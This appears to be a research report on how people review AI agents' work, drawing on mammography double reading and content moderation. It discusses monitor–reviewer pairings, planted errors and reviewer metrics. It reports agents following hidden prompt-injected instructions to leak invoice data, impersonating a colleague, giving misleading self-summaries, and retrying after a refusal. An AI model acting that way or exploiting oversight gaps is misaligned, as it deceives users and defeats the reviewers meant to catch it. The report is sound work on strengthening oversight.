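The trial changed two things at once, so its results don't show how much of the benefit came from the scores and how much from the marks on the images. Older software that only marked suspicious areas did less well. In a 2008 study summarised in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, one reader with such software found as many cancers as two readers but recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for two readers.

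In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, radiologists could not see the AI's results, and any case it scored above a set level went to a joint discussion, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. One radiologist plus the AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a margin of error from no gain to a 9% gain.

### When the AI is wrong

Readers who can see an AI's verdict may copy its mistakes, as England's second readers copied some recalls. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with advice they were told came from an AI system. The researchers made the advice wrong for 12 images. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of images when the advice was right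 and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%.

The categories were finer than recall or no recall, so a wrong category did not always mean a missed cancer. Even so, people who could normally do the task well deferred to a machine much of the time.

Warren's arbitrators had the opposite tendency and dismissed AI flags that were right. The two results are compatible because the conditions differed. Dratsch's radiologists received advice before making up their minds, and that advice had been right on the previous ten images. Warren's arbitrators were settling disputes between a colleague and a system that raised many false alarms, and by the end most of them only "somewhat trusted" it. People may well adjust their trust to how reliable a system usually is, which helps them little when a case is unusual.

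### Pairing a reviewer with an AI monitor

When an AI company has a monitor filter transcripts for a person, this isn't double reading, because the person sees only what the monitor flags. Both must flag a problem before anyone acts on it, which is the "both must flag" column in the table of correlated misses. If the monitor and the person each catch 80% of problems, together they catch 64–80% in this arrangement, whereas two readers who could each raise a case independently would catch 80–96%. The person's review reduces false alarms but cannot recover problems the monitor missed.

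A company could regain some of the benefit of double reading by letting either the monitor or a reviewer act alone. Warren and colleagues suggest that cases where the AI is very confident could skip arbitration and go straight to recall. Similarly, a monitor could pause an agent by itself when it rates the agent's behavior as very suspicious, and the company could require two people to dismiss such a flag. Reviewers could also read some transcripts that the monitor had passed.

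Mixing those transcripts into the ordinary queue would also hide the monitor's verdict, which reviewers otherwise know as soon as they receive a transcript. They would record their own judgement, then see the monitor's score and the step it flagged. The step matters because Warren's arbitrators rejected many correct flags that pointed to the wrong place. The drawback is that reviewers would spend time on transcripts that are nearly all harmless.

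A second reader adds little if it rarely catches anything, even if its misses are independent of the first reader's. In Anthropic's experiment with hired testers, the correlation between the testers' misses and auto mode's works out to only about 0.09, but the testers caught so little that they added almost nothing to what auto mode caught. Two AI monitors may each catch most problems, but if they come from the same model, they could easily miss the same ones.

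### A second reading or a wider search

A reviewer with a spare half hour can reread a transcript that a colleague has cleared or read one that nobody has looked at. Suppose a share q of the transcripts already read contain a problem, and a share u of the unread ones. If reviewers each miss a share p, with correlation r, a second reading finds q × p × (1 − p) × (1 − r) problems on average, and a first reading of a new transcript finds u × (1 − p). The second reading finds more when

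u ÷ q < p × (1 − r)

With p at 20% and r at 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.1, so a second reading is better only if unread transcripts are less than a tenth as likely to contain a problem. If reviewers miss 60%, the threshold rises to 0.3, so second readings make more sense for weaker reviewers.

In the invented week described earlier, 0.8% of flagged transcripts contained a problem, so the threshold is 0.08%. The rate among transcripts that the monitor passed was far lower, at about 0.0002%, so rereading flagged transcripts would find many more problems than reading the same number of passed ones for the first time. But a company whose staff read 50 of 100,000 flagged transcripts has 99,950 left unread. Unless its second filter is very good, reading another 50 of those would probably find more problems than rereading the first 50.

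This calculation changes when false alarms are a serious problem, because a wider search produces more of them, whereas double reading with arbitration reduced them in England. It also doesn't apply to a single irreversible action, such as deleting a production database. Reviewing other transcripts is no substitute for checking that action, and a second person's opinion may be worth the wait even if it rarely changes the decision.

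MASAI suggests a way to divide reviewers' hours when a monitor can rank cases well. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of the cancers detected by Norwegian screening. About a tenth of MASAI's cases received that score, and these got two readers. If the software ranked MASAI's Swedish cases equally well, cancers were some 60 times as common among them as among the rest. A company could likewise have its most suspicious transcripts read twice, along with a random few of the others to estimate how often its reviewers disagree.

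## What speed and accuracy targets do to reviewers

What employers measure and reward also affects how carefully people review. Content moderators, who decide whether social media posts break a platform's rules, often have targets for both speed and accuracy. They judge language and context all day, and the rules keep changing.

### A shift at a Facebook contractor

*The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019) is one of the most detailed accounts of content moderation, though it is now several years old. Newton interviewed a dozen current and former moderators in Phoenix, Arizona, who worked for Cognizant, a contractor for Facebook (now Meta). Moderators took posts from a queue in no particular order, so a racist joke might come just before a video of a murder. For each post, they had to decide whether it broke the rules and, if so, which rule. Removing a post for the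 wrong reason counted as an error.

A moderator whom Newton calls Miguel spent less than 30 seconds on each post and handled up to 400 a day. He had no official quota, but managers asked him to explain himself when his daily number fell into the 200s. He could raise his hand to ask a more experienced colleague for help, but doing so took time. Facebook usually changed its official policy every other Wednesday and issued further guidance almost daily, through a feed that did not show posts in order. Six people told Newton that they had made mistakes after reading an outdated post at the top of the feed.

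Miguel, who moderated Facebook posts for Cognizant, made about 1,500 decisions a week. Facebook selected 50 or 60 of them at random, a Cognizant auditor reviewed the same posts, and Facebook's own staff checked some of the auditor's decisions. The target was 95% accuracy, but his site's score was usually in the high 80s or low 90s. Moderators who stayed below 95% risked losing their jobs. At Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, the target was 98%, which many moderators apparently could not meet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019).

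Miguel had two 15-minute breaks, half an hour for lunch and nine minutes of "wellness time" for recovering from upsetting posts. He had to click a browser extension whenever he left his desk. Some moderators used wellness time to go to the toilet when fewer people were queuing for it, until managers told them to stop.

Facebook replied that these stories did not reflect the daily experience of most of its contractors. On a company visit, Newton met five volunteers with their boss beside them. They said they felt safe and supported, and one said most posts were mild. Neither group was a random sample of the roughly 1,000 moderators at the site.

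### Fewer moderators and more software

Platforms have since moved much of this work to software. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was already doing half of Meta's content review in June. TikTok is also replacing moderators with AI, and some of those it dismissed are fighting back (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). Layoffs at the two companies have affected hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain (Israel, 2026, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*).

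Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, who work at Meta, write in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) that software now makes nearly all decisions and that people mostly measure how good those decisions are. But practice has varied between platforms. According to *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), X reported that people were involved in 99.75% of the more than two million hate speech removals in its 2024 transparency report.

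Meta says that in its latest tests, AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations, but it does not explain in its statement how it counted mistakes. Meta employees told the Guardian that the software often removes posts it should leave up, and that some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

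The moderators who remain probably see harder posts. *The People Behind the Screens*, a report by the international trade union federation UNI Global Union, argues that AI leaves people the cases it cannot handle. If so, an unchanged target for seconds per post becomes harder to meet.

### Guessing the auditor's answer

In Phoenix, accuracy meant agreement with the auditor. As Miguel pointed out, if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, his decision counted as correct. Scoring agreement also gives moderators a reason to act against their own judgement. Suppose a moderator is 70% sure that a post breaks the rules, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the auditor would leave it up. The moderator protects the score by leaving it up too, so the employer gets a guess about the auditor's opinion instead of the moderator's own.

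Moderators could appeal when an auditor marked a decision wrong, which they called "getting the point back". They had no reason to report a post that both they and the auditor had misjudged, so appeals could only raise the score. Some also put pressure on auditors in person. One former auditor told Newton that moderators had confronted him in the car park five or six times in a year, and that he had begun bringing a gun to work.

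Some posts are also ambiguous enough that good judges disagree. If two auditors who work independently agree on only 92% of posts, an equally good moderator will also score about 92%, and can reach 95% only by learning one auditor's habits. An employer can measure this limit by having two auditors judge the same sample. It can also hide the moderator's decision from the auditor, as some breast screening centres hide the first reader's decision from the second.

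A small sample makes the score partly a matter of luck. In an audit of 55 decisions, a moderator whose true rate of agreement is 95% would miss the target about half the time, and one at 97% would miss it in nearly one week in four. Auditing also doesn't necessarily improve the work. Agarwal and colleagues cite research on the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly chose 5–10% of draft decisions for quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how many cases later came back to the board.

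Auditors who share a rulebook and training with the people they check may also share their mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose a check based on users' appeals. If a platform removes D posts and later reverses R of those removals, and at most a share e of the reversals had some other cause, such as new evidence or goodwill, then

share of removals that were wrong ≥ (1 − e) × R ÷ D

In their example, a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, then reverses 47,000 of a million removals. It has broken the promise unless more than 36% of those reversals were made for reasons other than a wrong removal. This holds however few users appeal, because unappealed mistakes only add to the total. But a platform can pass this check by granting fewer appeals, and passing does not prove that its decisions are good.

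Public reporting rules allow the same trick. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and explain how they calculated them. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the law doesn't define accuracy or require a target. A platform could count every decision that survives an appeal as accurate and raise its score by rejecting more appeals.

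### How a high score hides misses

Accuracy can mislead even if the auditor is always right. If 1 item in 200 is bad, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time and catches none of the bad items. The table compares this reviewer with the three from the earlier signal detection example. Each sees 20,000 items, 100 of them bad.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Bad items missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
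|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 99.5% |
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 20 | 1,990 | 90.0% |
| More reluctant to flag | 65% | 4% | 35 | 796 | 95.8% |
| Less able to tell the difference | 65% | 10% | 35 | 1,990 | 89.9% |

The reviewer who catches the most bad items would fail the targets in both Phoenix and Tampa. The same person would pass in Phoenix by flagging less readily, but would miss 35 bad items instead of 20. A reviewer who has become much worse at recognising problems loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, because 19,900 of the 20,000 items are harmless. An accuracy target therefore encourages reviewers to flag less readily, which they already tend to do when problems are rare.

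Random audits would be slow to reveal this. With bad items this rare, a weekly audit of 55 decisions would include one only about one week in four. Bad items are usually less rare in moderators' queues, which consist of posts that users or software have already flagged.

An employer can avoid the problem by scoring reviewers on how much harm their errors do, weighing misses against false alarms in the same way as when deciding whether more flagging is worthwhile. In the table, the reviewer at the start does best if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, and the reluctant reviewer does best if a miss is only as bad as 50. That weight may be hard to choose, but scoring on plain accuracy also sets one, because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

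### What people skip when they hurry

Managers can see how long every item takes, but they learn about accuracy only from the items that auditors pick. In Phoenix, an error had roughly a 1 in 27 chance of reaching an auditor. A moderator who is short of time can therefore take less care, usually without being caught.

For *To let content be or not be* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 moderators in India about how they make decisions. The moderators routinely received around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That is nearly four times as many as Miguel handled on his busiest days, and it leaves 19 seconds per item with no breaks. Chatterjee watched moderators work through screen sharing and saw them choose the quick cases and leave the complex ones. On some platforms, moderators were more likely to remove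 a post than make it less visible, because removing it took two steps instead of four.

The number of steps would be easy to change. The same problem could arise when reviewing agents if approving a request takes one click while refusing it requires a written explanation. A reviewer with a speed target would then have a reason to approve requests because approving is faster.

Pay can add to the pressure. UNI Global Union surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than 40 in six countries. Many interviewees said productivity bonuses made up as much as half of their pay. Some watched videos at double or triple speed, and a moderator in Tunisia said daily targets had more than doubled in a year. The labour rights group Equidem interviewed 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines. In IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, it describes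 workers losing pay when they miss targets. Equidem wants to cap bonuses at 25% of pay, according to Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*.

Both groups campaign for workers, so people with complaints may have been more willing to talk to them. Moderators who spoke to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) were more divided. Many thought their targets were attainable, others thought they were unsustainable, and several had lost their jobs for missing them.

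None of these studies compared the same moderators under different targets, so they cannot show how many errors the targets cause. The targets plausibly cause some, since airport screeners' hit rates fell over a session mainly when images came quickly. But rewards can also improve reviewing, as larger rewards for finding rarer items did in the experiments by Hadjipanayi and colleagues. A bonus for output, by contrast, pays as much for a post the moderator skims as for one that takes careful thought.

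Penalties can stop people from admitting doubt. Cognizant offered coaching and a remedial programme before it dismissed anyone, but three former moderators told Newton that the process was often a pretext for getting rid of people. A reviewer who expects to return to work after retraining, as airport screeners can, has less reason to hide mistakes than one who expects to be fired.

### Distress and attempts to reduce it

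Moderators' work can also harm them. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. About a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. On a 40-point scale, those who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points worse than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The weekly and monthly group scored about the same as people who rarely saw any.

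The survey questioned everyone only once and had no comparison group from other jobs, so it can't establish that the content caused the distress. Of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved. But 80% of the staff responded, which makes the results more trustworthy than those of earlier surveys that anyone could join anonymously online.

Altiorem reports that more than 100 content moderators in Kenya have sued Meta and its contractor Sama over mental health and union-busting, and that a Spanish court has recognised one moderator's trauma as a work injury. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that 30 former moderators in Kenya are seeking 3.6 billion shillings. Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026) reports that the Kenyan moderators' dispute with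 Meta was still going on in November 2026.

UNI Global Union wants to limit the most disturbing content to one hour a day and five hours a week, with no output targets for it and regular rotation to milder work. Spence and DeMarco's results give some support to avoiding daily exposure, but they don't show that one hour is safe or two hours harmful. Rotation between queues hasn't been tested directly either. It would at least prevent cases like one the union describes, in which a team leader gave one worker all the sexually explicit content because they were good at it. But more people would have to learn each queue's rules. Telus Digital, a large contractor, told TIME that it believes it already meets all eight of the union's demands, which include these limits.

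Facebook lets moderators blur images or view them in greyscale, but there is little evidence that this protects them. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 309 people to judge 32 images, most of them disturbing, either unaltered, blurred or in greyscale. The three groups had about the same worsening of mood and anxiety, and about as many unwanted memories of the images. In a second experiment, 365 people chose a format. Most of the 110 who picked blurring or greyscale said it had softened the impact, but the measurements showed no benefit.

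Few of the participants were moderators, and the sessions were short. Lewitzka and colleagues discuss an earlier study of working moderators, which found that greyscale improved positive mood and blurring reduced it. Neither changed negative mood. Everyone in that study saw unmodified images first, so expecting an improvement may have affected their answers.

Softening hateful language has had similar results. Park and colleagues had 80 people moderate 100 comments. Some saw milder paraphrases or versions that hid which group a comment attacked. They praised the software in interviews but were no less tired or upset than participants who read the originals. Employers should therefore not rely only on asking staff whether a protective tool works.

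Neither change clearly reduced accuracy. In Lewitzka's experiments, people in every group recognised more than 13 of the 14 clearest violations, but they had no moderator's quota to meet. Moderators told UNI Global Union that they often switched blurring off because it hid details they needed and their performance scores fell. So a target can discourage people from using a protective tool, whether or not the tool works.

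The evidence for counselling is also mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who used wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but their general distress was not significantly lower.

### Why employers set targets

Users have an interest in accuracy and speed targets for moderators. A user whose post is removed can reasonably expect that another moderator would have made the same decision, and an employer can check this only by comparing decisions. Delay also harms users, because a threat stays online until a moderator reviews the report, and a wrongly removed post stays down until a moderator reviews the appeal.

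Careful review also costs money. Ten more seconds on each of 1,500 items would add more than four hours to a moderator's eight-hour shift, so the employer would need about 50% more staff. The employer may decide that this is worth paying for, but it cannot decide without knowing how long reviews take.

Numbers can also protect reviewers from unfair managers. A moderator in Portugal told UNI Global Union that some colleagues handled three or four times as much content as others, and that managers dismissed the complaint. A count of items per person would have shown whether the complaint was true.

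These are good reasons to measure speed and consistency, but they do not require a quota for each person. An employer can set a target for how long items wait and meet it by hiring more people or sending fewer items for review. This would achieve most of what Mitchell and colleagues want from their proposal to drop output targets. Breast screening in England already works somewhat like this, with a minimum caseload and a yearly test but no set pace.

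### Measures for people who review agents

An employer of agent reviewers could use several measures, and reviewers could game all of them.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How a reviewer could game it | What the employer has to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate on planted errors | Whether the reviewer catches known problems | Flag everything, or learn to recognise planted items | Decisions on planted items |
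| False alarm rate | How much needless work the reviewer causes | Flag less, or raise doubts privately so they don't count | All flags, and someone else's verdict on each |
| Review time relative to complexity | Whether approvals come too fast for anyone to have read the material | Leave the transcript open while doing something else | Time per item, and perhaps scrolling and mouse movements |
| Override rate, the share of agent requests that the reviewer refuses | Whether someone approves nearly everything | Refuse a few harmless requests | Every approval and refusal |
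| Requests for more evidence | Whether the reviewer looks further when the stakes rise | Ask routine questions and ignore the answers | Files opened, searches and messages |

Hit rate and false alarm rate work only when used together, and the employer can weight them by the harm that misses and false alarms cause. They require relatively little surveillance, since the employer needs to know what reviewers decided but not how they spent each minute. Their main drawback is that scoring reviewers fairly requires many planted items.

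The override rate has no correct value for an employer to use as a target. If 1% of requests deserve refusal, a reviewer who refuses 1% at random matches that rate but stops only one bad request in 100. A sudden change in the rate is more informative. If a team that used to refuse 3% of requests now refuses 0.5%, either the agents have improved or the reviewers have stopped reading, and planted errors can help show which.

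A reviewer's time needs to be compared with a benchmark, such as the median time that colleagues take on transcripts of similar length and risk, but an expert may still be quick for good reasons. Review time is most reliable as a measure when it is extremely short, because nobody can read a 1,000-word plan in five seconds. An employer that punishes fast reviews will teach people to wait before clicking. It may then feel it needs to track their mouse or eyes to catch them, which would soon put reviewers under the kind of monitoring that moderators in Phoenix complained about.

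Employers can easily discourage requests for evidence by accident. In Phoenix, asking a question took up the moderator's time, and managers discouraged staff from raising issues with Facebook. An employer that wants reviewers to investigate should leave the time spent on questions out of any speed measure. It could also track investigation only on planted items, for example by checking whether the reviewer opened the folder that a planted command would have deleted. This is harder to game than a count of questions, since reviewers don't know which items are planted, and the employer doesn't have to log everything people read.

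If an employer ties retraining or pay to any of these measures, hit rate and false alarm rate are the best candidates, once each reviewer has seen enough known items. The other three are more useful as warnings. If a team's review times fall, a manager might offer a break, reduce the queue or ask what has changed. The manager needs only the team's figures for this, so the employer can hide individual times from managers and delete them after a few weeks.

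## Whether these findings apply to reading AI agents' work

Airport screeners, mammography readers and content moderators mostly judge short items, one at a time. A reviewer of AI agents may spend half an hour on a transcript and still not know whether the agent did anything wrong. Some of the findings about schedules, planted errors and second readers should still apply to this longer work, but others probably won't. Researchers have begun to test how people supervise agents, but only in short sessions and mostly with participants who don't review for a living.

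### Minutes or hours instead of seconds

The screeners in Buser's field study saw about seven images a minute, and English mammography readers took about a minute per woman. But in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 247 crowd workers took 10 to 40 minutes to rate each record of agents talking to each other. A full investigation can take longer. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), thorough review of a single transcript can require extensive research, and people often need AI's help to do it.

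The specific airport limits on session length therefore don't carry over. Reading one transcript could take longer than a 20-minute session, and a reviewer who stopped partway would have to work out again what the agent was doing. The finding that people miss more when items come quickly is more likely to apply. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This fits the airport results, but it doesn't prove that slower reading improves detection, because fixing a defect also takes time. Approving single commands is closer to screening bags, because each decision takes seconds.

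A screener looks for a weapon in a single X-ray image, but the evidence of an agent's failure may be spread over many steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent follows hidden instructions in a vendor's note and copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, so nothing in the request looks wrong. Even a single command can hide what the reviewer needs to see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script means approving whatever the script contains.

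*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests that reviewers should look early in a run. An AI model annotated 95 failed runs and placed the typical error about a fifth of the way through, long before the failure became visible. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. In another run described in the paper, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Someone who read only the end of that record would see the agent waiting but not the mistake that caused it. A reviewer who takes over halfway through a run has missed the part where most errors begin, so it makes more sense to rotate reviewers between transcripts than at fixed times.

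### Failures that do not look alike

Becker's students improved only at finding the kinds of target that the researchers planted. This is a bigger problem for reviewers of agents than for screeners, because agents' failures often don't resemble each other the way guns do. In the programming experiment, all the hidden defects were in short Python functions, yet the rate at which people resolved them ranged from 8% to 75%. In the 75% task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing it with an ordinary or cancelled charge did not reveal the defect. Someone had to think of entering a charge with an equal refund and notice that the balance was not zero.

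Because these defects vary so much, planted errors are less likely to make reviewers better at catching defects in general. Employers can still use them to measure how well reviewers catch known kinds of failure, provided they plant many different examples. A reviewer's score on only six defects this varied would depend largely on which six were chosen.

A screener can keep a bag off the plane, but refusing an agent's bad request may not stop the agent. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limit. A score that counts each refusal as a success would not reflect this.

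### Disagreement about what counts as a failure

Agents' work may have no test like the biopsy that can usually settle whether a woman has cancer, and qualified people disagree when they judge it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics judged whether 40 data analyses by agents contained major errors, with three reviewers per analysis. Their agreement beyond chance was weak, at 0.30 on a scale similar to kappa. Agreement was no better among the crowd workers in *Inter-Agent Influence*. On 53 transcripts that two people rated, they gave the same answer to 68% of the questions in one part and 76% in the other, but much of that agreement would have happened by chance, so kappa was only 0.27 and 0.14.

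People also change their standards after seeing an agent's work, as some participants did in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. One had asked a web agent for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, noticed that it had returned five of the six, and decided that five was probably good enough.

Disagreement of this kind weakens the case for double reading. If two readers disagree because the rule is vague, an arbitrator adds a third opinion but doesn't establish who was right. Such disagreement also makes hit rates less meaningful, because someone has to decide which transcripts contain a real problem.

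Clear rules remove some of the difficulty. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compared a person's verdicts with those of AI judges that each looked for one narrow kind of misbehaviour. For two kinds, the person and the judge agreed on every case that the person could decide. For another, they disagreed on three cases, in which the agent had edited only comments or documents while answering a question. The written rule counted any edit, but the person had ignored edits that didn't affect the program. In two further cases, the person thought the transcript had too little evidence to decide. Reviewers therefore need a "can't tell" option, or their guesses will count as judgements. Planted errors and second readers should work best for violations of explicit instructions, such as deleting a file the user had said to keep.

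### Agents that explain their own work

Unlike a bag, an agent's work comes with the agent's own plans, reasoning and summaries, and reviewers rely on them. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed experienced developers, who often treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done. One looked at the plan and the final result and did not care what happened in between. Another said that the agent was wrong about its own reasons roughly 10% of the time, and sounded just as confident when it was wrong. Some took agreement between two different agents as a sign that both were right. One developer, however, read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system. The interviews did not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through.

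In one of the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve employees of a technology company judged whether a web agent had answered questions correctly. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when a flowchart showed the agent's steps, and 65% when the display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each display came with different questions, and part of the gap may be due to their difficulty. But people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

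Hit rates from baggage screening and mammography may therefore overestimate how many problems reviewers catch when they read the agent's own account. A second reader may also add less, because two people who trust the same misleading summary will miss the same problem. The evidence on automation bias should apply well, as should the case for hiding the first reader's verdict. An employer could also hide the agent's summary until the reviewer has recorded a judgement.

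Asking another AI model to explain the transcript would not necessarily make the work easier. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), programmers who had AI help with reading code had a higher measured workload, regardless of the program's size or their experience. The paper's explanation is that they still had to understand the code and also had to check the AI's answers.

### New models change what reviewers see

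Weapons change slowly, but an agent can behave differently after its developer updates the model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes teams that keep old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade can break the agent's workflow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also warns that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last.

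Model changes mostly weaken scores that take a long time to collect. At the airport's planting rate, a reviewer would need more than four months to see 100 planted transcripts, and the company might have changed models several times by then. If reviewers flag less after a change, it could mean that the new model is better or that they no longer know what to look for. Employers would have to record new failures from each new model and keep some old ones for comparison. The prevalence effect should remain, and it could get worse if better models fail less often.

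### What people catch when they supervise agents

Companies depend heavily on such supervision, but the best-known figure for this comes from a small sample. In Pan and colleagues' survey of 86 deployed systems, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, but that percentage is based on only 31 answers, so it represents about 23 systems. Respondents could choose several methods, and 52% chose evaluation by an AI model. Some teams sent cases to experts when the model was unsure and checked a random sample of the rest. The survey did not measure how many errors the human evaluators caught.

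Several experiments did. The table includes two described earlier, Yan's simulated day and Anthropic's test with hired testers.

| Study | Reviewers | What they judged | Share of items with a problem | Problems caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | Requests from an office agent | 50% | 45–76%, depending on the display |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, last study | 12 technology employees | A web agent's answers | 50% | 54% |
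| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | A coding agent's programs | 67%, half of them hidden | 39% of hidden defects |
| Yan | 113 people without a software background | A personal agent's actions | 39% | About 60% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 professional testers | A coding agent's commands | One per session | 13.6% |

The lowest rate comes from the only study in which problems were rare, so the other rates may be too high for ordinary work, where reviewers wouldn't find a problem in every second or third item.

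Hossain and colleagues give the most detail. Each participant made 12 decisions using one of four displays, and the researchers recorded refusals of both harmless and unsafe requests. Their totals allow a rough calculation of sensitivity and criterion.

| Display | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 seconds |
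| Exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 seconds |
| Exact action, user's instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 seconds |

More information made people better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, and also more willing to refuse. The usual short prompt therefore causes some misses that no break or rotation would prevent. After adjustment, the last display led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the full log, but this could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. The last display also didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers would need about twice as long per request as with the short prompt, or 2.2 hours a day instead of 1.1 for someone with 240 daily requests.

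The new display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested last did not help people catch more errors. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the old display and 4.8 with the new.

In the programming experiment, participants did more than the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, but in 23 the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. They spent a larger share of the time without typing when they fixed the defect (62%) than when they missed it (43%), while cursor movement didn't indicate whether they had fixed it. An employer that used mouse activity to identify careful reviewers could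 therefore penalise them for stopping to think.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested supervision of a web agent on sites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with a box already ticked to share personal data. Its 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing eight others. Averaged across the 16 kinds of trick, participants avoided the trick 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. Operator accounts for part of the difference, because in an earlier test it had avoided 11 of the tricks by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, participants avoided the trick 33% of the time alone and 54% as supervisors. Supervisors often stopped the task when something looked odd, without identifying the trick. They also noticed less of the page, because they were following what the agent was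 doing.

People who aren't expecting a test may do worse. *Are You Sure?* (2026) gave participants realistic tasks without warning them that their agent might be compromised. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, people rarely noticed.

These experiments are good evidence that people miss many of an agent's mistakes even when fresh. But none of them varied session length, breaks, the rate of planted errors or the number of readers, so an employer cannot use them to choose a schedule.

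### Older advice on code review

Programmers have reviewed each other's code for decades, and their experience may be a useful guide to reviewing agents' work. In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM advised inspectors to stop after two hours because he had found that they caught fewer errors after that and recovered once they had done something else. In 2006, SmartBear, which sells code-review software, published a study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco that advised programmers to read no more than about 400 lines at a time and fewer than 500 lines an hour.

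Neither rule came from a controlled test. Fagan relied on experience at IBM. The Cisco study counted the defects reviewers reported, not knowing how many they had missed, and compared defects per line with lines read per hour. The number of lines affects both figures, so a long, simple change looks hurried and poorly reviewed even if someone read it carefully. The rules are reasonable starting points for an experiment, but they aren't evidence for a limit on reviewing agents' work.

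### An experiment on session length, planting and second readers

A company or research institute could test all three by randomly assigning professional reviewers to different conditions:

- **Session length:** 30 minutes or two hours, finishing the current item before each break.
- **Planting rate:** planted failures in 2% of items or in 10%.
- **Second reader:** reviewers work alone, or know that a colleague will independently judge the same items.

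Each reviewer would get one option from each line, which makes eight combinations. Everyone's results would count in all three comparisons, so the experiment would need no more people than a test of one change. (It would need roughly four times as many to detect an equally large interaction, such as planting helping only in long sessions.)

The researchers would score everyone on the same 2% of items, which contain realistic failures from agents running in isolated systems. The group with heavy planting would also see extra failures that do not count towards the score. Some of the scored failures should resemble the extra ones and others should not, to show whether practice with one kind helps with another. The researchers would measure the false alarm rate using harmless items that look suspicious. They should also analyze people in their assigned groups even if they stop early, because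 otherwise the long sessions would include only the reviewers who could cope with them.

The number of planted failures depends on the smallest change that matters. For an ordinary comparison of two hit rates, p₁ and p₂, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

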